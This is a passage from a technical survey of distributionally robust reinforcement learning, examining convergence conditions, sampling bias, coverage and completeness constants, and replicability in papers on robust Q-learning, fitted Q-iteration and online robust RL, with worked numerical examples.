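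Roy and colleagues extended the approach to a learner without access to the nominal probabilities. Without them, the learner can't compute how much probability the adversary can remove from an outcome before reaching zero, so their algorithm ignores that limit and uses a set that may be too large. Even with a table, the algorithm needs γ(1 + b) < 1, where b measures the mismatch. At γ = 0.9 and b = 0.05 the condition holds, but the guarantee still allows an error of 82 percent of the largest action value. With linear features and any mismatch, β must be below 0.71.

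Some approximators need no restriction. An averager gives each state a weighted average of the new values, so it can't increase the largest error. Tamar and colleagues point out that ΠT is then a contraction regardless of what the adversary does. The simplest averager is state aggregation, in which a group of states shares one value. If the two states in the example shared one value, each round would multiply it by γ for every s. Robustness can also help aggregation. In *RAAM*, Petrik and Subramanian (2014) use a robust MDP to make the policy less sensitive to the error that aggregation introduces, which lowers the bound on lost return by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). *Kernel Based Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2019) extends this work beyond aggregation.

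However, averagers don't extrapolate. Dividing Hopper's eleven numbers into intervals is a form of state aggregation, so ensuring convergence this way means either returning to 10¹¹ cells or using cells so coarse that very different postures share a value.

### Estimating a worst case from one transition

The remaining premise, that estimates are right on average, is hard to satisfy even in a table. In ordinary learning, the reward plus γ times the value of the observed next state is an unbiased estimate of the updated value, but a worst-case update has no such simple estimate.

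Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.9, leading to a state worth 1, and fails with probability 0.1, leading to a state worth 0. With a chi-square set of radius 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of failure to 0.195, so the worst-case average is 0.805. Now suppose a learner estimates this average from a single transition, treating it as the whole distribution. A chi-square adversary can't add new outcomes, so it can't change the estimate, which is 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Averaging many such estimates therefore gives about 0.9, the value without an adversary. With two transitions per estimate, the average is 0.872, which is still too optimistic.

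A generative model can reduce the bias by supplying many next states for the same state-action pair. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the number of samples existing methods need per update typically grows at least as fast as 1/ε, where ε is the target accuracy. But an agent that learns from its own experience in a large environment may never see the same state twice.

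Wang and Zhang avoid the repeated samples by simplifying the adversary. For small sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, the worst-case average is roughly the nominal average minus √(2σ) times the standard deviation of the next value, where σ is the radius. Their algorithm keeps running averages of the next value and its square, and needs only one new sample per state-action pair in each round. But the simplified update is guaranteed to contract only if γ(1 + √(2σ)) < 1, so at γ = 0.95 the radius must be below 0.0014. They write that this limit matters mainly for the worst-case analysis and that their results often hold for much larger radii. Approximating the adversary can therefore bring back a limit on the discount factor even with an exact value table, as in their tabular theory.

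### Choosing an easier adversary

Wang and Zou's *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) also uses R-contamination. A single transition gives an unbiased estimate of the nominal part of the worst-case value. The rest depends only on the lowest state value, so it requires no sampling if the learner can find that value.

This removes the bias but does not guarantee a contraction. In the two-state example, R-contamination multiplies a negative weight by γ(0.9 + 0.3R), which exceeds 1 at γ = 0.95 when R is above about 0.51. With function approximation, Wang and Zou therefore use gradient descent instead of repeated fitting. The loss is the squared distance between the current values and the values after one update and fit. According to *Convergence of Distributionally Robust Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025), the resulting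 finite-time bounds are for convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. The loss is not convex, so this may not be where it is lowest. Roy and colleagues prove convergence to a local minimum for a similar loss, including for smooth nonlinear approximators.

The loss can be zero when the values are badly wrong. In the example, if one round multiplies a negative weight w by f, the loss is proportional to (1 − f)²w². When f is 1.026, repeated fitting diverges, but gradient descent returns the weight to zero. When f is 1, which happens at γ = 0.95 with R near 0.51, every negative weight has zero loss, so the learner could stop at values of −1,000 and −2,000 for two states whose true values are zero. Tamar and colleagues decided against methods of this type because "not much can be said about the solution itself" without a contraction.

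Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, design uncertainty sets to suit what a learner can estimate. An actor-critic method uses one parameterised function for the policy (the actor) and another for its values (the critic). For one of their sets, a simulator draws several next states for the same state-action pair, and the adversary reweights those samples. The estimate is unbiased because the set is defined through the samples, but the simulator must be able to return to a state.

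Another of their sets measures the distance between two distributions by the difference in their average features. If the values are linear in the features with weights w, moving the average features by at most σ can lower the average value by at most σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector without the weight on any constant feature. The worst case is then the ordinary target minus a penalty that depends only on the weights, so the learner doesn't have to search for the worst state, which is an advantage in a large environment.

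The drawback is that disturbances are now measured only by their effect on the average features, so two distributions with the same average features are at distance zero, however different they are. This does no harm if the true values are linear in the features, but otherwise the adversary may miss changes that matter. The penalty doesn't restore the contraction either. In the two-state example it has the same effect as moving probability σ, so a negative weight again diverges at γ = 0.95 and σ = 0.3. The convergence proof requires a radius below a multiple of (1 − γ)/γ, a ratio that equals 0.053 at γ = 0.95 and 0.010 at γ = 0.99.

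*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) applies a critic of this kind to problems where the policy must also satisfy constraints. For neural networks, it adds a similar penalty on all parameters except the last layer's bias. In its tests, the method satisfies the constraints, but a robust version of an earlier algorithm does not. However, the penalty is derived for values that are linear in fixed features, so it is a heuristic when used with a network.

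### Removing the square root

Mandal and colleagues give up neither the standard uncertainty sets nor large discount factors. The 2025 version of their paper covers total variation sets and needs a number of transitions of order 1/ε⁴. The 2026 revision covers chi-square sets and starts from a standard formula for the worst case:

worst-case average = max over η of { η − c √E[(η − V(s′))₊²] }, with c = √(1 + σ).

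Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the expectation E is over next states in the nominal environment. As in the method of Shi and colleagues, the search is over a single number, here η. For the action that fails one time in ten, the best η is 1.85 and the formula gives the correct value, 0.805.

The bias now comes from the square root. One transition gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation under the root, but the root of that estimate is too small on average. With η fixed at 1.85, the average result from single transitions is 0.854 instead of 0.805, which removes about half of the adversary's effect.

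To remove the root, Mandal and colleagues use the identity

√z = min over u > 0 of ½(z/u + u),

whose minimum is at u = √z. If z is 0.99, then u = 1 gives 0.995, which is correct to four decimal places, and u = 2 gives 1.25. For any fixed u, the right-hand side contains z itself and not its root, so a single transition gives an unbiased estimate. The learner looks for the η and u that make the resulting expression as large as possible. A poor choice of either makes the estimated worst case too low on average and never too high, whereas the bias from single samples makes it too high.

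A table could hold one η and one u for each state-action pair. In a large environment, the learner approximates both with functions shared across pairs. η is linear in a set of features, and u is a small positive floor ℓ plus a nonnegative function. The floor prevents division by numbers close to zero but adds a small bias of its own.

Liang and colleagues use a more direct method in the tabular setting, tracking a running average of the squared term and then taking its root. Mandal and colleagues point out that the slope of the objective can jump from 1 to 1 − c√p at the lowest next-state value, where p is the probability of reaching that value. The smoothness that Liang and colleagues assume in their convergence proof is therefore not guaranteed.

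### Freezing the target

An unbiased estimate still leaves the problem that ΠT may not contract. Mandal and colleagues deal with it by holding the target fixed for a while, a device that deep reinforcement learning already uses under the name of target network. Their algorithm works in blocks:

1. It freezes the current action values and clips them to the range from −1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ), which contains all possible true values when rewards are between −1 and 1.
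2. It uses the next N transitions to learn η and u for these frozen values.
3. It freezes η and u, and uses K further transitions to fit new weights to the robust targets.
4. The new weights define the frozen values for the next block.

All transitions come from one continuous trajectory in the nominal environment, without resets and without a generative model. Within a block, fitting weights to a fixed target is an ordinary regression and raises no question of contraction. Between blocks, the proof compares the new values with the exact robust update of the old ones, which does contract by γ. Everything that separates the two goes into an error term. After B blocks, the expected largest error in any action value is at most

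γᴮ × (initial error) + 1/(1 − γ) × { e_K + (γ/μ)[ e_N + E_η + (c/2)(E_u + E_u²/ℓ) + cℓ/2 ] + E_Q }.

The terms e_K and e_N are sampling errors that shrink as K and N grow, and cℓ/2 is the bias from the floor. The number μ measures how well the data distinguish the features from one another. E_η and E_u measure how well the shared functions can represent the best η and u. The bound holds for every γ below 1.

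If the features are poor, collecting more data does not remove E_Q, E_η or E_u. Lowering the floor reduces its bias but increases E_u²/ℓ. These errors grow when the learner turns its value estimates into a policy, because picking the action with the highest estimated value can lose up to 2/(1 − γ) times the error in the values. At γ = 0.99, an E_Q of 0.001 allows a value error of 0.1 and therefore a loss of 20, where the largest possible value is 100.

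E_Q is the hardest of the three to keep small. It is the largest gap, over all value functions the learner could hold, between the exact robust update and its fitted and clipped version. Mandal and colleagues stress that E_Q can be above zero even when the learner can represent the correct values, and the two-state example shows how large it can be. A chi-square set of radius 0.36 permits exactly s = 0.3 there, so the theorem applies. With unlimited data and an exact worst case, each block is one round of ΠT followed by clipping at ±20. A negative weight still grows in magnitude by 2.6 percent per block until clipping stops it, and the estimates settle at about −10.3 and −20, although both states are worth zero. E_Q is 7.6, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 152, but clipping alone limits the error to 20.

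Frozen targets and clipping therefore turn possible divergence into a bounded error, but they do not make ΠT converge to the right answer. The bound is informative only if the features stay nearly closed under the robust update. In a table they always are, and E_Q is zero. For hand-picked features, E_Q involves a maximum over all states and all weights, which nobody can compute directly in a large environment.

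### How long a trajectory the bound requires

If the features are good enough for accuracy ε, a trajectory of length of order 1/ε⁶ suffices, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from the floor, whose bias must be of order ε, so ℓ must shrink in proportion to ε. The gradients used to learn u grow as 1/ℓ², which makes the sampling error of order 1/(ε²√N), and reducing that below ε requires N of order 1/ε⁶. Halving the error therefore requires 64 times as much data, compared with four times for the tabular method with a generative model. The condition on the features also tightens as ε shrinks, because their error terms and the floor bias must add up to less than (1 − γ)ε/4.

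The other factors are larger still. Reducing the floor bias to ε requires ℓ of order μ(1 − γ)ε. Substituting this into Mandal and colleagues' scaling for the sampling error makes N grow as 1/(μ⁶(1 − γ)¹⁰ε⁶). Their features have length at most 1, so μ is at most 1/d for d features. With 387 features and γ = 0.99, the factors in μ and 1 − γ alone multiply to more than 10³⁵. The formula no longer contains the number of states, but the requirement is no more practical than the tabular one for the discretized Hopper. Mandal and colleagues describe their tuning as sufficient but not optimal, so a better analysis may reduce these powers considerably.

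### A cliff and a pendulum

Their experiments needed far less data than the bound suggests. The tabular experiment uses a grid in which the direct route to the goal runs along a cliff. The agent's move goes wrong with probability 0.1 in training, and the chi-square set of radius 0.1 includes probabilities up to 0.195. After 6 million transitions, the learned values were closer to the exact robust values with floors of 0.1 and 0.3 than with a floor of 1, as the theory predicts. The ordinary learner did better near the training conditions. The robust learner chose a route away from the cliff and stayed closer to the robust optimum as moves went wrong more often. The grid is small enough to compute the exact robust values, so this test measures the quantity in the theorem.

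The other experiment replaces the linear functions with neural networks. The task is to swing a pendulum upright by choosing among three torques. In training, a faulty motor reverses each nonzero torque with probability 0.1, and the uncertainty set allows reversal probabilities of up to 0.25. An ordinary deep learner first trains for 150,000 steps. Copies of it then continue with either ordinary or robust targets for 30 blocks of 3,000 steps, and every copy gets the same number of value updates.

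Over ten training runs per method, the copies differed little when reversals were rarer than in training. At a reversal probability of 0.25, one robust version outscored the ordinary learner by 129 points per episode (95 percent interval 95 to 164), and a version with separate networks for η and u outscored it by 125. Mandal and colleagues chose the settings on five other runs, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than many. The test also comes close to the true worst case, because the pendulum's motion is otherwise deterministic and a chi-square adversary can change only how often the torque reverses. The adversary would depart from a constant 0.25 only where a reversal helps the agent.

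The theorem doesn't cover the pendulum test, because it assumes fixed linear features and a finite MDP. In the test, the features change during training, the learner reuses old transitions from a buffer, and fitting the networks is a non-convex problem. Mandal and colleagues call extending the analysis to such learners an open problem, and describe the test as a study of implementation, without a comparison against other robust algorithms. The pendulum is also a small environment, despite its continuous state. Its state consists of two numbers, and dividing each into 100 intervals would give a table of 30,000 entries, one-eighth of the 240,000 training steps.

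## What can replace the number of states in the bounds

A useful bound for Hopper or an Atari game has to replace SA, the number of state-action pairs, with a quantity that stays small because of some special property of the environment, the data or the approximator. Theorists have tried coverage, the number of features in a linear model, and the number of times the learner's estimates can still prove wrong in new situations.

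### Fitting robust values to a fixed data set

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that learns from a fixed set of N transitions from the nominal environment. Their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration, uses a total variation set of radius ρ. To avoid searching for the worst state, they assume there is a fail-state, which gives zero reward and which the agent can never leave. For a robot, this could be lying on the floor, unable to get up. Rewards are never negative, so no state is worth less than this one.

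The adversary's best choice is then to take probability ρ away from the best next states and give it to the fail-state. For the earlier action that fails one time in ten, the worst-case average with ρ = 0.1 is 0.8. The learner can get this number from nominal transitions alone:

worst-case average = max over η of { (1 − ρ)η − E[(η − V(s′))₊] }.

The best η here is 1. In general, the best η is the value above which the adversary removes outcomes. Unlike the formula for chi-square sets, this one has no square root, so a single transition gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed η.

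Robust fitted Q-iteration learns a function g(s, a) that supplies η for every state-action pair. It repeats three steps:

1. It holds the current action values fixed and writes V(s′) for the largest of them in state s′. It then chooses g to minimise the average of (g(s, a) − V(s′))₊ − (1 − ρ)g(s, a) over the data.
2. It computes the robust target r + γ[(1 − ρ)g(s, a) − (g(s, a) − V(s′))₊] for each transition, where r is the reward.
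3. It fits new action values to these targets by least squares.

After m rounds, the agent picks the action with the highest value in each state. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, its worst-case return falls short of the best possible by at most

γᵐ/(1 − γ)² + √C(√(6ε_c) + γε_dual)/(1 − γ)² + 16/(ρ(1 − γ)³) × √(18C log(2|F||G|/δ)/N).

The algorithm chooses the action values from a set of functions F and chooses g from a set of functions G, and |F| and |G| are the sizes of these sets. The number of states does not appear in the bound, but the other quantities can depend on it.

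C measures coverage. It is the square of the largest ratio, over all policies and state-action pairs, between how often the policy visits a pair in the nominal environment and how often the pair occurs in the data. Suppose an agent makes 20 two-way choices in a row, and every combination leads to a different state. No data set can make all 2²⁰ of these states common. With γ = 0.9, C is therefore at least 160 million for any data set, and with 40 choices it is at least 2.6 × 10¹⁸. The required N is proportional to C.

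The logarithm of |F||G| is roughly SA for a table, and for a network it grows with the number of weights. Two networks with 17,410 weights each, a size suitable for a small control task, give a logarithm of about 772,000 at 32 bits per weight. With γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.2 and C at its minimum of 1, limiting the last term to 1 requires about 9 × 10¹⁶ transitions. Counting similar functions more carefully would lower this figure. Still, if a task has two actions and a state of four numbers, each divided into ten intervals, its table needs only 20,000 entries.

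Part of the requirement must come from the proof method, because the bound grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, even though the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Function classes that are closed under the update

ε_c measures how far F is from Bellman completeness, the property that the robust update of any function in F is also in F. It is the largest mean squared error, over the data, between such an update and the closest function in F. ε_c resembles the error E_Q in Mandal and colleagues' bound, but it averages over the data instead of taking the worst state. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, keeping the loss from ε_c below 10 requires a root mean square error below about 0.0004, for values that can be as large as 100.

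Adding functions to a class can make it incomplete. In the earlier environment with two states, no rewards and equally likely next states, a class that contains only the zero function is complete. If we add a function with values 1 and 2, its ordinary update with γ = 0.95 is 1.425 in both states, so the class must also contain that function to be complete. The update of that function is 1.354 in both states, so the class must contain that one too, and so on forever.

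Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a dilemma in designing an approximator. A richer class is more likely to contain the right answer, but it also has more updates to represent. In their example, representing one unknown target without prior knowledge takes a class of eⁿ functions. A complete class has to represent the updates of all eⁿ functions, which may take e^(eⁿ) functions. Because the data requirement grows with the logarithm of the class size, it would then rise from order n to order eⁿ.

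Mao and colleagues cite a proof by Foster and colleagues that offline learning can be impossible without completeness, even from data that cover the environment well. They also prove lower bounds. If the only guarantee is that the learner's function classes contain the correct value function and visit ratios of one particular policy, no algorithm can be sure of finding a better policy than that one, even with good data. These results concern ordinary learning, which is the robust problem with an uncertainty set of radius zero.

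### CartPole and Hopper with a fail-state

Panaganti and colleagues test their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration, on Hopper and on CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They average results over 20 runs. When they change the strength of the push or disturb the actions in CartPole, the algorithm does better than ordinary fitted Q-iteration and DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method. It does about as well as a method that trains on data from several versions of the environment. When they change the stiffness of Hopper's leg joint, the algorithm's reward stays almost level at first and then falls more slowly than that of the non-robust methods.

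Neither simulator has random transitions, which limits what these tests can show. When an action always leads to the same next state, with value v, the best η is v and the worst-case average is (1 − ρ)v. The robust target is then r + γ(1 − ρ)v, which is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. For example, with γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, robust learning is the same as ordinary learning with a discount factor of 0.495.

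In CartPole, every step until the pole falls earns a reward of 1, so for any discount factor above zero, the best policy is to keep the pole up as long as possible. The robust and ordinary learners therefore have the same optimal policies, as in Wang and Zou's Garnet tests, and the robust learner's advantage must come from easier learning. In Hopper, the discount factor affects which policy is best, because speed also earns reward. Comparing the robust learner with ordinary fitted Q-iteration at the smaller discount factor would show whether the learned function g contributes anything.

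### Covering one policy under all permitted dynamics

A learner may not need data about every policy to find the best one. In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues require the data to cover only the optimal robust policy, but under all dynamics in the uncertainty set. They define a coefficient C* by dividing how often this policy visits each state-action pair by how often the pair occurs in the data, squaring the ratio, averaging it over the data, and taking the largest average over the uncertainty set.

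The algorithm first finds the transition model that best fits the data and retains every model close to that fit. For each policy, it then computes the worst return over these models and the uncertainty set around each. It chooses the policy with the highest doubly pessimistic estimate. For total variation sets and n episodes of length H, the shortfall is of order H²√(C*L/n), where L is a logarithmic measure of the size of the model class.

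In a table, L is of order S²A, but it can be much smaller if the state consists of several variables and the next value of each depends on only a few current values. For the discretized Hopper, L would be of order 3 million if the next value of each of the eleven state variables depended on three current values. A real jointed robot does not have this structure, because the acceleration of one joint generally depends on the positions and speeds of all the others.

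The coefficient is also infinite if a permitted disturbance can lead to a state that is absent from the data. A total variation set allows the adversary to put probability on any single state. If states are continuous and the nominal transitions spread probability smoothly, every single state has probability zero in the data, so C* is always infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Chi-square sets avoid this problem. With a chi-square set of radius σ, C* is at most (1 + σ)^(H−1) if the data come from the optimal robust policy. This limit is about 12,500 for σ = 0.1 and H = 100.

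### Uncertainty about a few shared factors

Liu and Xu, in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can implement Blanchet and colleagues' algorithm in practice. They get a method that runs by assuming a linear MDP in which each state-action pair has d nonnegative features that sum to 1. Every next-state distribution is then a mixture of d fixed distributions, called factors:

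P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)μ_d(s′).

The adversary can change each factor independently, by up to ρ in total variation distance. If one factor describes where a skidding car ends up, changing it affects every state and action in proportion to its chance of a skid. The r-rectangular sets of Goyal and Grand-Clément use the same idea.

Placing the uncertainty on the factors solves the completeness problem. The worst-case value of each factor is a number that does not depend on the current state, so the robust action values remain linear in the features. At each step of the episode, the learner solves d one-dimensional problems instead of one for every state-action pair.

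Liu and Xu's better algorithm gives less weight to transitions with noisier outcomes. If the data cover all the features about equally well, its shortfall after K episodes is of order dH · min{H, 1/ρ}/√K. The factor min{H, 1/ρ} reflects the same effect as in the tabular case, where a total variation adversary narrows the gap between good and bad states. Liu and Xu also prove that the data must cover what the optimal robust policy visits under the worst permitted dynamics, whereas in an ordinary linear MDP, coverage under the nominal dynamics is enough.

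How much this helps depends on the number of factors, d, which in a deterministic environment is essentially the number of states. A mixture puts all its probability on one next state only if every factor in it does, so a deterministic environment needs a separate factor for each state that can follow another. The deterministic 5 by 5 grid needs 25 factors, and Hopper's simulator needs as many as there are states it can move to.

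Even for the grid, the theorem for Liu and Xu's simpler algorithm requires more than 20,449 d²H²/κ episodes, where κ measures how well the data cover the features and is at most 1/d. With d = 25 and H = 100, this is at least about 3.2 trillion episodes.

### The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* introduces a measure of difficulty that applies to tables, linear models and networks. The measure is based on the residual of a candidate value function, which is the difference between the candidate's value for a state-action pair and its robust update there. The correct value function has a residual of zero for every pair.

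Suppose the learner tries a sequence of policies, each of which visits state-action pairs with certain probabilities. A new policy's visits are independent of the earlier ones if some candidate's average residual x under the new policy satisfies

|x| > ε + √(x₁² + x₂² + …),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are its average residuals under the earlier policies. In other words, the new visits expose an error that the earlier ones did not reveal. The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, D, is the length of the longest sequence in which each policy's visits are independent of those before it. In a table, an error in one entry shows nothing about the others, so D is of order SA. With d linear features, about d well-chosen policies are enough to determine all the weights, and D is of order d.

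The algorithm learns online, by acting in the nominal environment:

1. It keeps a set of candidate value functions that are consistent with the data so far.
2. It chooses the candidate that predicts the highest return from the starting state and follows that candidate's policy for one episode.
3. It adds the new transitions to the data.
4. It fits a function g for each candidate, as in robust fitted Q-iteration, and uses it to estimate the candidate's squared residuals.
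5. It discards candidates whose error is too far above the smallest achievable error.

If the most optimistic candidate is right, its policy is optimal. If it is wrong, the episode should produce evidence against it, and D limits how often this can happen. The paper measures performance by regret, the sum over episodes of each policy's shortfall in worst-case return. For K episodes, its bound is of order

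H·B·√(D·K·log(|F||G|)) + ε_dual,

where B depends on the uncertainty set. The average shortfall per episode would thus fall as 1/√K.

In a table, both D and the logarithm are of order SA, so the data requirement grows with S²A². The paper calls its results near-optimal, but the lower bound it lists for total variation grows only with SA. The two differ by a factor of SA, which is 2.7 trillion for the discretized Hopper. The result is better in the linear case, where the regret for total variation sets is of order dH² · min{H, 1/σ}√K and exceeds the best earlier bound for this model by only a factor of H.

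Two details of the theorem look wrong. The bound adds ε_dual once, but the paper's own lemma allows an error of this size at every step of every episode, which would contribute KHε_dual. The average shortfall would then stop falling at about Hε_dual. The data requirement for Kullback–Leibler sets also cannot be right. It is proportional to σ², so it falls to zero as the set shrinks to the nominal dynamics, where the learner still needs data to solve an ordinary learning problem.

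For a neural network, D could be enormous. A network with 34 hidden units in two layers, three for each of the eleven numbers and one to combine them, can represent a spike that is nonzero in only one of Hopper's 10¹¹ cells. If a class contains all such spikes, its functions can have an error in any one cell without affecting the others. D may still be smaller, because it counts only visits that the candidates' own policies produce, but the size of the network isn't enough to determine by how much.

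The experiments do little to settle this. They use CartPole with random actions, weaker pushes and poles of different lengths. Across three training runs, the robust agent earns nearly twice as much reward as DQN when 30 percent of actions are random, and close to the maximum of 500 for every pole length. But the radius and another setting were chosen separately for each type of disturbance.

The published pseudocode also doesn't perform the theorem's update. It adds a correction, (g − v)₊ − (1 − σ)g, to the next state's ordinary value v, and trains g to bring this correction to zero, or to within 0.5 of zero in some tests. When that training succeeds, the agent learns from the ordinary target or one close to it. The reported gains are therefore not evidence that the robust update works with a network.

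### A room that training almost never reaches

Online learning has a more basic limit, because a state can be rare in training and common in the worst case. In a corridor of 100 steps, for example, suppose the agent moves forward at each step with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves through an exit, which gives a reward of 1. The corridor ends in a room with two buttons. One gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives nothing, and the agent must learn which is which.

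In training, the agent reaches the room about once in 10³⁰ episodes, so its choice of button hardly affects its average return. But a chi-square adversary of radius 1 can raise the probability of moving forward from 0.5 to 1 at every step, and it will, because the exits are worth more to the agent than the room. The agent then always reaches the room, and its worst-case return is 0.5 or 0 depending on which button it presses. Until it has seen the room, it can only guess which button is better, so no algorithm can learn a good robust policy in a realistic number of episodes, even though the environment has just 102 states and two actions.

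He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, prove a general result of this kind. Their supremal visitation ratio is the probability of a state under the worst-case dynamics divided by its probability under the nominal dynamics, maximized over policies, steps and states. In the corridor, it is 2¹⁰⁰. They prove that for total variation, Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets, every algorithm has a regret of order at least √(ratio × K) in some environment. The ratio is 4ᴬ in one family of environments with A actions, where a critical state has an exponentially small probability in training and a substantial one in the worst case.

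He and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret depends on the ratio in the same way. They report essential flaws in two of the lemmas behind Dong and colleagues' online bound, which contains no such ratio, and conclude that those results are invalid.

The corridor is also a counterexample to the chi-square version of the Bellman–Eluder bound. With σ = 1, a permitted shortfall of 0.1, and constants and logarithms left out, that bound is about 2 × 10¹⁷ transitions, after which the agent would almost certainly still not have seen the room. The error is in the first step of the proof, which bounds the regret by average residuals under the nominal dynamics. A wrong value for a button contributes almost nothing to that average, although it determines the worst-case return.

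A fail-state prevents this problem for total variation sets. With one, as He and colleagues prove, the adversary never makes any other state more likely than it is in training and only sends the agent to the fail-state, where no decision matters. This is why Panaganti and colleagues need coverage only under the nominal dynamics. According to He and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2024) need only that the lowest robust value is zero. Without such an assumption, a total variation adversary could send the agent to a room that is impossible to reach in training, and no amount of data would be enough.

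The assumption makes the theory tractable by limiting which disturbances the model can represent. A slippery floor makes a robot fall more often, but it also puts the robot more often in awkward postures from which it could recover if trained to. If the model's only disturbance is a sudden fall, training provides no incentive to learn those recoveries.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, extend the online approach to several agents, each with its own rewards and uncertainty set. The goal is an equilibrium, in which no agent can improve its worst-case return by changing its behaviour alone. Tabular bounds for this problem grow with the number of joint actions, which is nearly 10 million for ten agents with five actions each. Ghosh and colleagues replace the numbers of states and joint actions with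 a robust multi-agent decoupling coefficient. This is the smallest number for which past residuals under the nominal dynamics limit the errors in predicted worst-case returns. Their regret bound is proportional to this coefficient times √K, plus terms for estimating the worst case.

The corridor is a special case with one agent, and its coefficient must be at least about 10²⁹ to cover a long run. The bound is still consistent with He and colleagues' result, but only because the coefficient now includes the exponential factor. The algorithm also evaluates every deterministic joint policy in every episode. A single agent with four actions on a 25-cell grid already has about 10¹⁵ such policies, even counting only those that don't depend on time. In an experiment with total variation sets, the method is much more resilient to changed transitions than its non-robust counterpart and competitive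 with an exact tabular method.

### Whether anyone can measure the constants

These results can be read as extending the tabular theory. Robust fitted Q-iteration has a tabular bound as a special case, and the linear model covers environments with infinitely many states. If a designer knows that ten random events drive a system and can write down the features, then d is known, completeness holds, and the bound can be computed. A more sceptical reading is that the results only replace the number of states with constants that may be just as large. This reading is harder to dismiss for a neural network, because most of these constants involve a maximum over all policies or all functions that the network can represent.

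| Quantity | In a small table with known dynamics | For a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-state | Known from the design | Known from the design |
| Coverage of all policies, C | Computable | Testing some policies gives a lower bound |
| Bellman completeness, ε_c | Zero | Testable for one value function at a time |
| Error in g, ε_dual | Zero | Measurable for one value function at a time |
| Coverage of features, κ | Computable | Computable if the features are frozen |
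| Robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, D | At most of order SA | Any sequence found gives a lower bound |
| Supremal visitation ratio | Computable | Requires the worst-case dynamics |

The tests of single functions are still worth doing. In a deterministic simulator, the best η for a state-action pair is the value of the next state, so an experimenter can compare it with g. To test completeness, the experimenter can train a new network to reproduce the robust update of an existing one and measure the remaining error. A large error may only reflect poor training, and a small one doesn't rule out large errors for functions the experimenter didn't try.

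*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* studies ε_dual indirectly, by varying the width of the network for g. Widening it from 64 to 256 units per layer raises returns in CartPole by 40 to 250 percent, depending on the disturbance. The paper argues that a wider network can only reduce ε_dual. That holds for the best function the network can represent, but training may not find that function, and the experiment measures return rather than ε_dual.

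He and colleagues do calculate their constant, the visitation ratio, in an environment with six states, ten actions and three steps. They can do so because the environment is small enough to list every state. The ratio there is 3 + 1/β, where β controls how often the agent reaches the important states in training. Lowering β raises the ratio, and the learned policy falls further short of the optimal one, as the theory predicts.

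## Learning one of a small list of policies in a table

The guarantees discussed so far concern changes in dynamics. Ordinary learners can also fail to be replicable, even in a small grid. Eaton and colleagues ran a standard algorithm twice on a gridworld with two goals, where a move goes astray 30 percent of the time. One run returned a policy that mostly reaches the left goal, and the other a policy that mostly reaches the right.

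### What it means for two runs to agree

Exact replicability is the ρ-replicability defined earlier, where the two runs share a random seed. Karbasi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning*, also study a looser property, approximate replicability. The two runs now have independent seeds, and their policies π and π′ only need similar action probabilities in every state:

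Pr[ max over s of κ(π(s), π′(s)) ≥ ρ₁ ] ≤ ρ₂.

Here κ measures how far apart two distributions are, for example by total variation distance.

In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues call an algorithm weakly (k, δ)-list replicable if every MDP has a list of at most k policies that contains the returned policy with probability at least 1 − δ. The list may depend on the MDP, but not on the data or the seed. The strong version applies the same condition to the whole trace, which is the sequence of policies the agent follows during training plus the one it returns. This matters in settings such as clinical trials, where the policies tried during training also affect people.

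The earlier 5 by 5 grid, with two interchangeable buttons for every move, illustrates how these properties differ. In this example, each cell has one clearly best move. The four learners below have already learned the best moves and only have to choose buttons.

| Learner | Exact | Approximate | Short weak list | Short strong list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets its seed pick a button in each cell | yes | no | no | no |
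| Presses each button with a probability that varies smoothly with its estimated value | no | yes | no | no |
| Tests two fixed policies on noisy data and returns the one that scored higher | no | no | yes | yes |
| Explores with whichever buttons look better so far, then returns one fixed policy | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every pair of columns differs in at least one row. The third learner also shows that two runs can disagree even when the list is short, since its list has two policies and its runs return different ones half the time. In general, a list of k policies guarantees only that two independent runs agree with probability about 1/k. *Replicability and stability in learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) compares list replicability with global stability, which requires some single output to appear with non-negligible probability. A learner with a short list is globally stable,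 but a globally stable learner may return outputs outside any short list most of the time.

### Why one policy is not enough

A list with a single entry would be ideal, but it is impossible even with one state and two actions. Suppose the average reward of action 2 rises gradually from well below that of action 1 to well above it. An accurate learner must almost always return action 1 at the beginning and action 2 at the end. With a fixed number of samples, the probability of returning action 2 changes continuously, so at some point it is one half, and at that point the list must include both actions. Runs that share a random seed can avoid this problem by using the seed to pick a random point at which the learner switches actions. Two runs then disagree only if the true values are close to that point.

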